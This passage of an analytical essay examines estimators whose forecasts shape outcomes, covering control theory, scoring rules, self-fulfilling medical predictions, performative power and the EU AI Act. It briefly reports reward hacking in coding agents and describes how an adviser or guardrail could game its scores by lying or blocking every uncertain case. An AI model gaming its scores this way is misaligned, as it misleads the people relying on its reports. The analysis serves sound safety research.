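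These results are weaker evidence about a neutral estimator than they may seem. Developers usually train today's language models to please people and complete tasks, and the 2026 study cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in coding agents. The models may already have tended to seek high scores before the experiments, and the feedback then directed that tendency. The speculator's loop doesn't need a model with this tendency because the loop itself is designed to increase the score. Researchers could run the same loop with a chat model and with a Predictor trained under LawZero's rules to find out how much harm comes from the loop and how much from the model.

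## What is lost when an estimator ignores how it will be used

If keeping an estimator separate from its users makes it less useful, developers will be tempted to train the two together. How tempted they are will depend on the task. In one well-studied class of control problems, they have nothing to gain from it, because an estimator designed without knowing its user's goals does as well as one designed to serve them.

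### A case where separation costs nothing

Suppose a ferry has to follow a straight route. Every minute, wind and current push it sideways by a random amount, and a satellite reading gives its position with a random error. Let x be the ferry's distance from the route, u the sideways movement the pilot orders and y the reading:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

The drift w and the reading error v are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The pilot wants to keep the average of qx² + ru² low, where q weights being off the route and r weights steering.

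Engineers call this a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, because the equations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (normal). *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) sets out the standard result. The best design has two parts that engineers can work out separately. A Kalman filter estimates the state from the readings, and a controller multiplies that estimate by a gain, just as it would if the estimate were exact. Treating the estimate as exact is known as certainty equivalence.

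For the ferry, let P be the variance of the filter's prediction just before a new reading. The filter moves its prediction towards the reading by a fraction K = P/(P + 1) of the gap. This leaves a variance of P/(P + 1), and the next minute's drift adds 1. In the long run P stops changing, so

P = P/(P + 1) + 1, which gives P² − P − 1 = 0.

The solution is P = about 1.618, the golden ratio, and K is about 0.618. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) credits Benavoli and colleagues with finding the link to the golden ratio in 2009. The calculation does not use the weights q and r.

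They do affect the steering. The pilot should order −L times the estimated distance, where L = S/(r + S) and S is the positive solution of S² − qS − qr = 0. With q = 1, the gains are:

| Price of steering r | Pilot's gain L | Filter's gain K | Predicted variance P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.618 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.618 | 1.618 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.618 | 1.618 |

A pilot who is saving fuel and one who must stay exactly on the route therefore need the same filter. An order to move two metres to the left shifts both the ferry and the filter's prediction by two metres, so the gap between them stays the same. With q = r = 1, the average cost is 2.24 a minute, of which 0.62 comes from not knowing the exact position. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that this part depends on the unavoidable uncertainty and not on the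 control policy. Designing the filter around q and r couldn't reduce it.

The filter needs the pilot's command as an input, but not the reason for it. LawZero's Predictor works similarly, since each query specifies an action but not how desirable it is.

The proof is harder than the cancellation makes it look. Georgiou and Lindquist explain that early continuous-time treatments assumed the size of the estimation error did not depend on the controller, so they did not rule out that a nonlinear controller might extract extra information from the readings. Georgiou and Lindquist's proof covers feedback rules that give a unique response to every possible course of the noise. It also extends to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise if the true conditional average replaces the Kalman estimate.

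### Actions that also gather information

Many actions affect what people can learn about a system, though steering the ferry does not affect how well anyone can see it. Around 1960, Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control for systems where an action both changes the system and reveals information about it.

*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a very small example. A machine with an unknown response θ receives an input u and returns y = θu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. If the uncertainty about θ has variance P before the trial, it has variance P/(1 + Pu²) afterwards, so an input of zero gives no information about θ.

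Suppose the ideal input is θ itself, the loss in each round is (u − θ)², and the engineer's initial estimate of θ is 0 with variance 1. If she treats that estimate as exact, she sets u = 0, learns nothing and does the same in every later round. Her total loss over ten rounds is 10 on average. If she starts with u = 1.41 instead, her expected loss in the first round is 3, but the variance falls to a third. Following her updated estimates in the other nine rounds adds at most 3, so the expected total is at most 6. The experiment is worthwhile only because there are later rounds. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes the same point about a similar toy problem, in which a controller that plans one step ahead may act cautiously but never experiments.

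Ignoring this effect can make control much worse. Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026), in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, study systems in which the action also changes what the sensors measure. They cite an example from earlier work where the controller designed by the separation principle is at a local maximum of the cost, so slightly different controllers do better. Their alternative plans ahead using both the estimate and its uncertainty, and it did better in two simulated systems under favourable settings. Both controllers used a Kalman filter that took the actions into account, and they differed only in how they planned.

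*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a broader separation principle in which the estimator passes on its whole probability distribution instead of a single best guess. A controller can then act optimally on that distribution, provided it has access to the right information when it decides. Dual control therefore requires the controller to value information, but the estimator can stay indifferent. But the controller's goal then determines which experiments take place, and so which data the estimator learns from.

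Researchers have not fully settled when the simpler rule of treating the estimate as exact is good enough. A classical theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse held that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, this rule is optimal if and only if actions do not affect the size of the estimation error. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) reports that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the "only if" part and gave a counterexample. Wang and colleagues add that the rule can still be optimal for a single step when the action changes the uncertainty, as long as the expected future cost stays the same.

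### Two controllers that cannot talk

The broader principle assumes one controller with a full memory. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much can change when two controllers share a task but have different information. In his problem, as Lu and Li (2026) describe it in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, the first controller sees the state exactly and may shift it, for a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. The second sees the shifted state through noise with variance 1 and tries to cancel it, and the square of whatever remains is added to the penalty. The second controller's best action is therefore its best estimate of the shifted state.

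Everything is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, so one might expect linear rules to be best. For the standard case, in which the initial state has a standard deviation of 5 and k = 0.2, they are far from it:

| First controller | Second controller | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | Matching linear estimate | 0.96 |
| Moves the state to +5 or −5, whichever has the same sign | Estimate that takes this rule into account | 0.40 |
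| Moves the state to +5 or −5, as above | Best linear estimate | 1.37 |

The two-value rule works because the first controller's action is also a message. The two values are ten units apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly ever hides which one the first controller chose. More elaborate rules lower the cost further. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reached a cost of 0.167, and *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) got its lowest cost, 0.171, from a rule with seven steps.

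Unlike the ferry's filter, this estimator needs a model of how another part of the system chooses its actions. If it is designed for linear behaviour, the two-value rule does worse than the best linear pair, because each part was designed without regard to the other. The estimator still doesn't need a goal of its own, since it only infers the state from the reading and the known rule.

Lu and Li also show exactly when linear rules are best. If the initial state has a standard deviation of at most one half, they are best for any k. For larger standard deviations, they are best only if k reaches a threshold, which is about 1.98 in the standard case and approaches 2 as the initial uncertainty grows. Signalling therefore helps when shifting the state carries a small penalty and the second controller would otherwise have little information about the state.

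### Training an estimator for a particular decision

These control problems assume that the estimator can calculate the correct probabilities. But a trained network makes errors, and some matter more to a given user than others. In the usual approach, called predict-then-optimise, developers train an estimator to be accurate and then feed its forecasts to a program that chooses the best decision. In decision-focused learning, they instead train the estimator to make forecasts that lead to better decisions.

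Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed an influential version. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the forecast costs and w(ĉ) the decision that looks cheapest under the forecast. The loss is the regret, the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of the truth:

regret = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c).

Suppose a driver can take a tunnel, which always takes 20 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 10, 12, 14 or 60 minutes at four equally common levels of traffic. The estimator forecasts the bridge time from the traffic level but can only fit a straight line. The next table compares the most accurate line with a line that gives this driver no regret. It also shows how well each line works for a second driver, whose alternative to the bridge takes 40 minutes.

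| Estimator | Forecast bridge times | Mean squared error | First driver's average regret | Second driver's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 1, 16, 32, 47 | 145 | 1.5 minutes | 0 |
| Trained for the first driver | 5, 11, 17, 23 | 351 | 0 | 5 minutes |

With the accurate line, the first driver takes the tunnel at the third traffic level, when the bridge would have been six minutes faster. The other line corrects this, but it forecasts 23 minutes for a bridge crossing that takes 60. That error doesn't matter to a driver who only needs to know whether the bridge will take more than 20 minutes, but it would badly mislead the second driver or an ambulance crew.

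The advantage disappears if the estimator can fit each traffic level separately. It then forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 60 minutes, and neither driver has any regret. More generally, when the cost is linear in the forecast quantities, the decision with the lowest average cost depends only on their true averages, so decision-focused training cannot improve on an estimator that gets those averages right. This fits Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, where their method could bring significant improvements, particularly when the prediction model had the wrong form.

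Regret is also awkward to train on. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the decision unchanged until, at some point, the decision switches abruptly, so the gradient is of little use. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother upper bound on regret, called SPO+. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that a later method had expected regret up to two orders of magnitude lower than SPO+. That comparison used the training set, so it is weak evidence about performance on new cases.

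An estimator can also reduce its measured regret by forecasting a tie, such as equal costs for every option. Its regret may then be calculated from a good decision that the forecast did nothing to identify. A stricter version of regret uses the worst of the tied decisions. In tests with the software library *PyEPO* (2022), the two versions gave almost identical results throughout training, so this loophole seems to matter little in practice.

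*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows that the behaviour of decision-focused learning can depend on the scale of the forecasts. When the forecasts are much larger than the true costs, training only pushes the estimator to copy the best recorded decisions, without accounting for how costly each mistake was. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) extends the method to forecasts that determine which plans are feasible, and *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) extends it to sequences of decisions.

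Decision-focused training applies optimisation pressure because it selects estimators by the results of the decisions they lead to. The pressure is milder than in the bank example, since the recorded travel times don't depend on the forecasts, so training can't reward the estimator for causing traffic jams. LawZero's rule against ranking Predictors by the consequences of their answers would still exclude decision-focused training.

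The first driver can get the same benefit without retraining the estimator. He can keep the accurate line and learn from experience to take the bridge unless the forecast exceeds 40 minutes. He then has no regret, and the second driver still has forecasts she can use. *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) describes a similar choice in control, where a controller can plan with the current best estimate of how a system behaves or with a separate model that developers tune for performance. Using the best estimate saves computation and tuning, but a separate model gives developers more freedom, which might improve results, and leaves the estimate unchanged.

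Such a correction can't recover information the estimator has discarded. If the estimator gave the same forecast at the third and fourth traffic levels, no threshold would let the driver distinguish them. Separation is therefore most harmful when the estimator has little capacity and reports a single number, and less harmful when it reports a detailed distribution.

### Scoring an adviser whose advice picks the action

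The travel records gave the times for both routes every day. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that any score for decisions becomes a proper scoring rule for beliefs if somebody always takes the best action under the reported belief. With complete records like these, an estimator scored by regret therefore can't do better on average than by reporting what it believes, though other reports may score equally well. But in practice, a driver only finds out how long his own route took.

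This gap in the records can let an adviser score better by lying. Suppose a regulator can try one of two plans to save the bank. The first would work with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.05. An adviser reports a probability for each, the regulator adopts the plan with the higher figure, and the adviser's forecast for that plan is scored by log loss, where lower is better. If the adviser is honest, the regulator adopts the first plan and his average loss is 0.67. If he instead gives the first plan a 0.01 chance and reports the second honestly, the regulator adopts the second and never tests the lie about the first. The second plan is nearly certain to fail, as he forecast, so his average loss is only 0.20.

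The adviser's figures affect only which plan the regulator tries, as with the investor's restructuring plans. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes an impossibility result by Othman and Sandholm (2010) for this situation. No scoring rule that treats all actions alike can give a single adviser the right incentives if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

One solution is for the decision-maker to act at random occasionally. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a model by Chen and Kash in which the decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that turns the adviser's reports into a probability of taking each action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) notes in its review of the field that honesty can be strictly best only if every action has some chance of being taken.

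Suppose the regulator adopts the better-looking plan 99 times in 100 and the other plan once. She then divides the adviser's loss by the probability of the plan she adopted. A loss on the unlikely plan is multiplied by 100, which exactly offsets how rarely she adopts that plan. The adviser's average loss is therefore the sum of his losses on both plans, which is 0.67 + 0.20 = 0.87 if he is honest and 2.77 + 0.20 = 2.97 if he tells the lie.

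In one of every 100 cases, this requires the regulator to adopt a plan she expects to fail, which lowers the average chance of rescue from 0.60 to about 0.595. The rare, heavily weighted losses also make the scores very noisy, so an estimator trained on them would need many more cases. If she chose the worse-looking plan less often, she would lose fewer banks, but the scores would be even noisier.

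Another solution restricts the scoring rule and lets the regulator always take the recommended plan. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (2022) likens the setting of Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's proper decision scoring rules to contracts that pay experts in proportion to what the decision-maker earns. A simple rule of this kind pays the adviser

u − (u − p)²,

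where p is his reported chance of success for the plan he recommends, and u is 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. The squared term rewards accuracy, and the first u is a bonus for survival. If a plan's true chance is s, an honest report earns s² on average, so recommending the first plan earns 0.36 and recommending the second earns 0.0025. Without the bonus, the averages would be −0.24 and −0.05, and the adviser would again prefer the plan that is almost sure to fail.

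The bonus makes the adviser honest by giving him the regulator's goal. This defeats the purpose of an estimator that is meant to have no preference between outcomes, though it may be fine for a human consultant. The rule also never tests what he says about the plan he did not recommend.

An adviser may also already have a stake in the decision, like the speculator who has bet against the bank. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules that restore the incentive to be honest in such cases. To use them, the regulator would need to know how much the speculator stood to gain, which the speculator has good reason to hide.

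*Joint Scoring Rules* suggests using at least two advisers who compete for a fixed total score. For each plan, the regulator believes whichever adviser is more optimistic. If one adviser falsely gives the first plan a 0.01 chance and the other truthfully gives it 0.60, she adopts it, and the liar's average loss is 2.09 higher than his rival's. An adviser no longer gains by steering her towards an easily predicted plan, because the task becomes equally easy for his rival. The regulator therefore doesn't need the random choice or the bonus. However, two copies of the same network might share an error that neither would expose.

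Guardrails have the same gap in their records, since developers never find out whether a blocked answer would have caused harm. If they scored a guardrail only on the answers it released, it could improve its record by blocking every uncertain case. Releasing some blocked answers at random would fix the incentive, but would occasionally let through answers the guardrail had flagged as dangerous. That might be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a guardrail that blocks instructions that could help someone make a weapon. *Beyond Self-Resolution* favours scoring advice against an outcome that becomes known whether or not anyone follows the advice. For a guardrail, this could be an expert's later verdict on a random sample of all proposed answers, including the blocked ones.

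## Who should be responsible for keeping the estimator separate

Expert verdicts on a random sample of answers would improve a guardrail, but they cost money, and a company that sells guardrails may not want to know how many useful answers its product blocks. Such checks will probably happen only if somebody has a duty to do them. That duty could fall on the estimator's trainer, the author of the Scaffold, the downstream user, or an outside auditor or regulator. One company may have several of these roles, but in the bank example we can assume they are separate: a software company trains the estimator, the forecasting office writes the Scaffold, depositors and investors use the answers, and a banking regulator supervises everyone.

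### What each party can see and stop

It makes little sense to hold a party responsible for pressure that it can neither detect nor reduce. What each party can do depends on the route:

| Route | Who can observe the pressure | Who can stop it | What each would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes the estimator influenced | The trainer, from its data and its records of how it chose between versions | The trainer | Trainer: data sources and every score used to choose a version. Scaffold's author: which forecasts it published, and when. User: which forecasts it acted on |
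| Choice among self-consistent answers | The Scaffold's author, by querying the estimator about other possible answers | The Scaffold's author, or a regulator that prescribes the rule | Trainer: how well the estimator predicts people's reactions. Scaffold's author: the rule, the rejected answers and their expected effects. User: any stake in the outcome |
| Downstream search for errors | The user who runs the search; the Scaffold's author if all queries pass through the Scaffold | The user, by searching less; the Scaffold's author, by limiting queries | Trainer: error rates on rare and unfamiliar cases. Scaffold's author: query limits and totals. User: how many options it compared |
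| Inclusion in a goal-directed system | The user; sometimes the Scaffold's author, from the pattern of queries | The user; the Scaffold's author, by refusing service | Trainer: known ways to build an agent from the estimator. Scaffold's author: the guardrail's threshold and running total. User: the goal and the actions open to the program |

The auditor is missing from the second column because it can observe very little unless the others disclose what they know. Its advantage is that it can combine their disclosures and notice when several investors' small searches add up to one large search.

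The software company can change this division of labour by publishing the estimator's weights. Anyone could then run the estimator without the office's Scaffold, and the office could no longer count queries, limit them or refuse service. Only the users could observe or stop the last two kinds of pressure. A trainer that publishes weights therefore bears some responsibility for those pressures, even though it never sees a search.

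### Audited judgement, a fixed rule, or openness

Bengio and colleagues make the trainer responsible for keeping consequences out of training. They leave every later selection to the Scaffold's audited criteria, but don't say who audits them. They regard deciding which event is harmful, and how much its risk may increase, as moral decisions that people should make.

The safety case's guarantee does not cover agentic Scaffolds, Predictors that interact with each other, or people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and cases where someone rigs the prior or the dataset so that even the correct posterior steers events towards harm. Someone other than the people who wrote the safety case has to take responsibility for each of these.

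The trainer's duties also overlap with those of the Scaffold's author. The design requires training to give questions about the harmful event at least a minimum weight, so that the loss reflects errors on the questions the guardrail will use. The software company therefore has to know which harms the office wants to prevent. If the office later decides to guard against panic withdrawals as well as bank failures, the company may have to retrain the Predictor.

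Heitzig wants to remove judgement from the choice between self-consistent answers. He proposes his set-valued rule as a tie-break for LawZero's Scaffold. He considers it about as auditable as a rule can be, because its only parameter is the kind of set the oracle may report. A regulator could rerun the calculation and check that the office announced the right set.

This would relieve the office of most of its responsibility, but much of that responsibility would pass to the software company, because a small error in the company's estimate of what happens if the office says nothing can turn a reassuring range into an alarming one. The office would also be choosing again if it then had to reduce the set to a single figure.

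Demski doubts that a system can be safe just because it disregards its own influence. In an online discussion, he described a purely epistemic system as one optimised only for accuracy, ignoring the causal effects of its predictions. He thought it would be relatively safe in some ways but did not endorse the design. If many people came to trust it, it could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling forecasts. He wants such systems to be as open as possible with users about questions that have several self-consistent answers, and to leave the important decisions to people. He also expects the systems to make some of these decisions themselves, and thinks they should take some responsibility for making them well.

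Another participant agreed that something should favour one self-consistent answer over another. The participant was wary of editing an estimator's beliefs, because training would keep pushing them back towards the evidence. Training would not undo a choice between self-consistent answers, since all of them fit the evidence equally well.

Demski's warning applies only partly to LawZero's Predictor, which can estimate the effects of its forecasts when the Scaffold queries it. The danger is that the office never requests these estimates, for example because it publishes the first self-consistent figure it finds. That would be the office's failure. The software company could make it less likely by supplying a standard query that lists all the self-consistent answers.

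### Can a scientist just report the probability?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether people who supply estimates can leave value judgements to the people who use the estimates. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He pointed out that we demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

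Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He added that a scientist can't judge how bad a mistake would be, because different people will use the same hypothesis for different purposes.

The bank example shows why this reply is appealing. Suppose one depositor would lose $50,000 if the bank failed and can move her money for $500. She should move it if the probability of failure is above 1 per cent. A small firm that would lose only $1,000, and would also pay $500 to move, should move only if the probability is above 50 per cent. If the office declares the bank "sound" or "unsound", it will mislead one of them. If it reports a probability of 0.30 instead, the depositor can leave and the firm can stay, and the office doesn't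 need to know anything about either.

Jeffrey's reply assumes there is one probability to report. Once the forecast affects the outcome, the office can correctly publish 0.30, 0.60 or 0.95, so telling it to "report the probability" doesn't settle which figure to print. It could try to publish the whole reaction function instead, saying that the bank fails with probability 0.30 if the forecast is 0.30 and 0.95 if the forecast is 0.95. But depositors would react to that announcement too, and how they reacted would depend on which half they took more seriously.

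The division of labour works better if the report is private. The office could show the regulator the full list of figures and their effects, and the regulator could decide which one to publish. The office would then report only conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey wanted, and an official with a public mandate would make the value judgement. LawZero's split between Predictor and Scaffold has the same structure. This structure preserves Jeffrey's position for the estimator by passing Rudner's problem to whoever controls publication.

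Rudner anticipated the appeal to probabilities, arguing that a scientist who settles on a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that this figure is right. A Bayesian can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That answer is less convincing for a trained network, because its developers have to decide when its approximation is good enough to use. For the bank, even a small error in the estimated reactions can rule out every answer except the most alarming one. A company that decides its estimates are accurate enough is therefore making the kind of decision Rudner described, and its standard should depend on what the office will do with the estimates.

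Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her cases, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from experiments on the chemical dioxin and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous risks excessive regulation, while counting them as healthy risks harm to the public. These judgements affect the final result even if researchers report it as a probability. LawZero's trainer will have to make similar judgements when it labels borderline records as factual observations or as mere claims.

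In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason to accept a claim, as when a company concludes that its product is safe because it wants to sell it. In the indirect role, a value affects how much evidence is enough, given how harmful a mistake would be. She allows only the indirect role when scientists assess evidence. The distinction separates training that gives extra weight to questions about harm, which affects where the Predictor is accurate, from training that rewards calming answers, which affects what it reports.

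An office that publishes 0.30 because it wants the bank to survive is using a value in the direct role. Douglas objects to this role because wishes would then replace evidence, but here the evidence supports all three figures equally. Choosing among them doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the office is limited to self-consistent answers. The choice is still a policy decision, and the objection to leaving it with forecasters is that nobody appointed them to make it.

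Douglas also argued that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, so they must consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors. They could hand this duty to others only by accepting close supervision of their work. Her argument covers the software company if it carelessly overstates depositors' reactions. It does not directly cover an accurate forecast of 0.95, because the office has made no error. But the duty exists because people should consider the harm they can foresee, and this applies equally to harm from a correct announcement.

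### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

A more practical version of the problem arises in medicine, where doctors use predictions to help decide whom to treat. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

Monitoring accuracy can miss such harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it decides to keep treating only those with the longest expected survival. Researchers train a model on past records, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The centre therefore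 stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts survival, it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

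The AUC can mislead. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and used to give them all radiotherapy. The treatment makes no difference to slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20 to 50 per cent for fast-growing ones.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
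| AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients die, yet the model appears to have improved because its use has widened the gap between the two groups, so its predictions now separate them better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment doesn't lower survival in either group, and the hospital starts treating only patients with good prospects, the AUC can't fall. This holds however accurate the model was on the historical data, so validating it at other hospitals beforehand would give no protection. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, they also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. These results are theoretical and simulated, so they don't show how often hospitals have harmed patients this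 way. But doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid over-treating patients with poor prospects.

A model's accuracy can also fall because people used its predictions well. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return soon after discharge, and arranges follow-up care for those at high risk. Without that care, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would return. If follow-up reduces the 40 to 15, the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56. A regulator who withdrew the model for poor accuracy would cause 25 more readmissions.

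In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, the direction of the change in AUC is informative once you know whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. Four of the eight combinations are harmful. The AUC rises in two of those and falls in the other two, so a regulator who sees only the AUC can't tell benefit from harm. The trainer should therefore at least disclose how doctors treated the patients in its data.

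Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of them now survive. The standard response, however, would be to retrain the model. The new version would predict 20 per cent, and the prediction would be correct because the centre would go on withholding treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing and so is useless for decisions. The retrained model would pass that test because its training data would begin after the harm had happened.

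It is more useful to ask how many patients survive compared with how many would have survived without the model. A randomised trial of the model's use could show this, but the centre's old records could not because they contain no untreated patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues complain that some medical guidelines and reviews still treat accuracy as enough reason to adopt a model.

In this example, the medical centre is mainly responsible, because it chose the rule "treat those who will live longest" when it needed to know whom radiotherapy would help. In the terms used for AI systems, the centre wrote a bad Scaffold around a good estimator. The researchers are also to blame, because they built the model to support that rule and could have warned that predicting how long patients will live is different from predicting how much treatment will help them.

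### Measuring who has influence

Job titles don't reliably show who can change outcomes. For example, a software company's forecast may influence nobody until a newspaper prints it. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a way to measure such influence directly. They developed it for digital platforms, where regulators struggle to apply older tests of market power because market boundaries are unclear.

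Let z(u) be the data that describe person u now, and z_f(u) the data that would describe the same person if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new predictor. The firm's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how far apart two sets of data are and E averages over chance. (Formally, the maximum is a supremum.) For the office, the people could be depositors, the data their monthly withdrawals, and the actions the figures it might publish. If publishing 0.95 would change the average depositor's withdrawals by $5,000, and no other figure would change them more, the office's performative power over withdrawals is $5,000.

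An investigator can estimate this without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. The effect of any single action gives a lower limit, because the definition takes the largest effect. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the slots in which a platform displays content. If moving a video up one slot makes people watch it more, the platform has at least some influence over viewing, and the investigator can take the size of the effect from existing studies. A regulator could try something similar if the office rounds its forecasts to the nearest ten per cent. Banks with estimates of 0.149 and 0.151 are almost alike, but the office publishes 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. Any difference in withdrawals would mostly be due to the published figure.

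The measure also indicates where strict training rules matter. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power gains little from steering people, so it can hardly do better than fit the data it already has. A company whose forecasts barely affect events can therefore train on later outcomes without much risk. Rules against training on those outcomes should apply first to widely trusted forecasters. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* proposes a similar tool to help practitioners choose between algorithmic and human intervention. It is a matrix that combines the strength of a prediction's influence with the severity of its effects.

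In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a monopoly has the most performative power, especially if it can tailor decisions to individuals. Competition reduces this power, and two firms with interchangeable services can have none. Yet several competing forecasters may be no safer than one. If two newspapers both print 0.95 and either report alone would start a run, each has little measured power over withdrawals, but together they have a great deal. The same problem arises with guardrails that act at the same time, and with competing offices that all use one company's estimator. A regulator should therefore also measure the influence of the shared estimator, treating its users as a single group.

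Performative power measures what a firm could do, not whether it did so or whether the effect was harmful. An office with a lot of it may have prevented a panic, for example. Performative power is more useful for deciding who needs supervision than for assigning blame afterwards.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. These categories don't match the four roles above, because a provider may have trained the estimator, written the Scaffold or done both. Depositors who only read a forecast are neither providers nor deployers.

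The most relevant duties apply to high-risk systems:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse |
| 10 | Provider | Examine data for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs |
| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers about the system's accuracy, limits and known risks |
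| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy; in systems that keep learning after release, reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs |
| 25 | Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system for high-risk use | Take over the provider's duties |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent human oversight, monitor the system and report risks |
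| 72 | Provider | Monitor performance after release, including interaction with other AI systems where relevant |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet in late 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 53 requires providers to document their models and inform companies that build on them, and Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 5 already bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but an honest forecast of 0.95 would probably not count as one.

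Article 15 mentions feedback loops, but it covers only biased outputs that return as inputs to a system that is still learning. It does not cover a frozen estimator that makes self-fulfilling forecasts, or a choice between two unbiased answers. The Act also does not expressly forbid a provider from selecting the next version of an estimator by its accuracy on events that the last version influenced. The duty to achieve appropriate accuracy might even encourage this, since the model in the radiotherapy example would look more accurate after it had done harm.

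Articles 9 and 72 of the EU AI Act could help if regulators interpret them broadly. A provider could treat self-fulfilling forecasts as a foreseeable risk and monitor patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Article 72 might also cover several estimators that interact, which LawZero's guarantee does not. But the Act does not explicitly require providers to consider self-fulfilling forecasts or monitor patient outcomes, so a provider that monitored only accuracy could claim to have complied.

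The Act has another gap, which affects the bank example. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individual people, but not forecasts of whether a bank will fail. The office could therefore publish the figure that ruins the bank without having any of the duties in the table, although financial regulation might still restrict it.

### Why the trainer should not answer for outcomes

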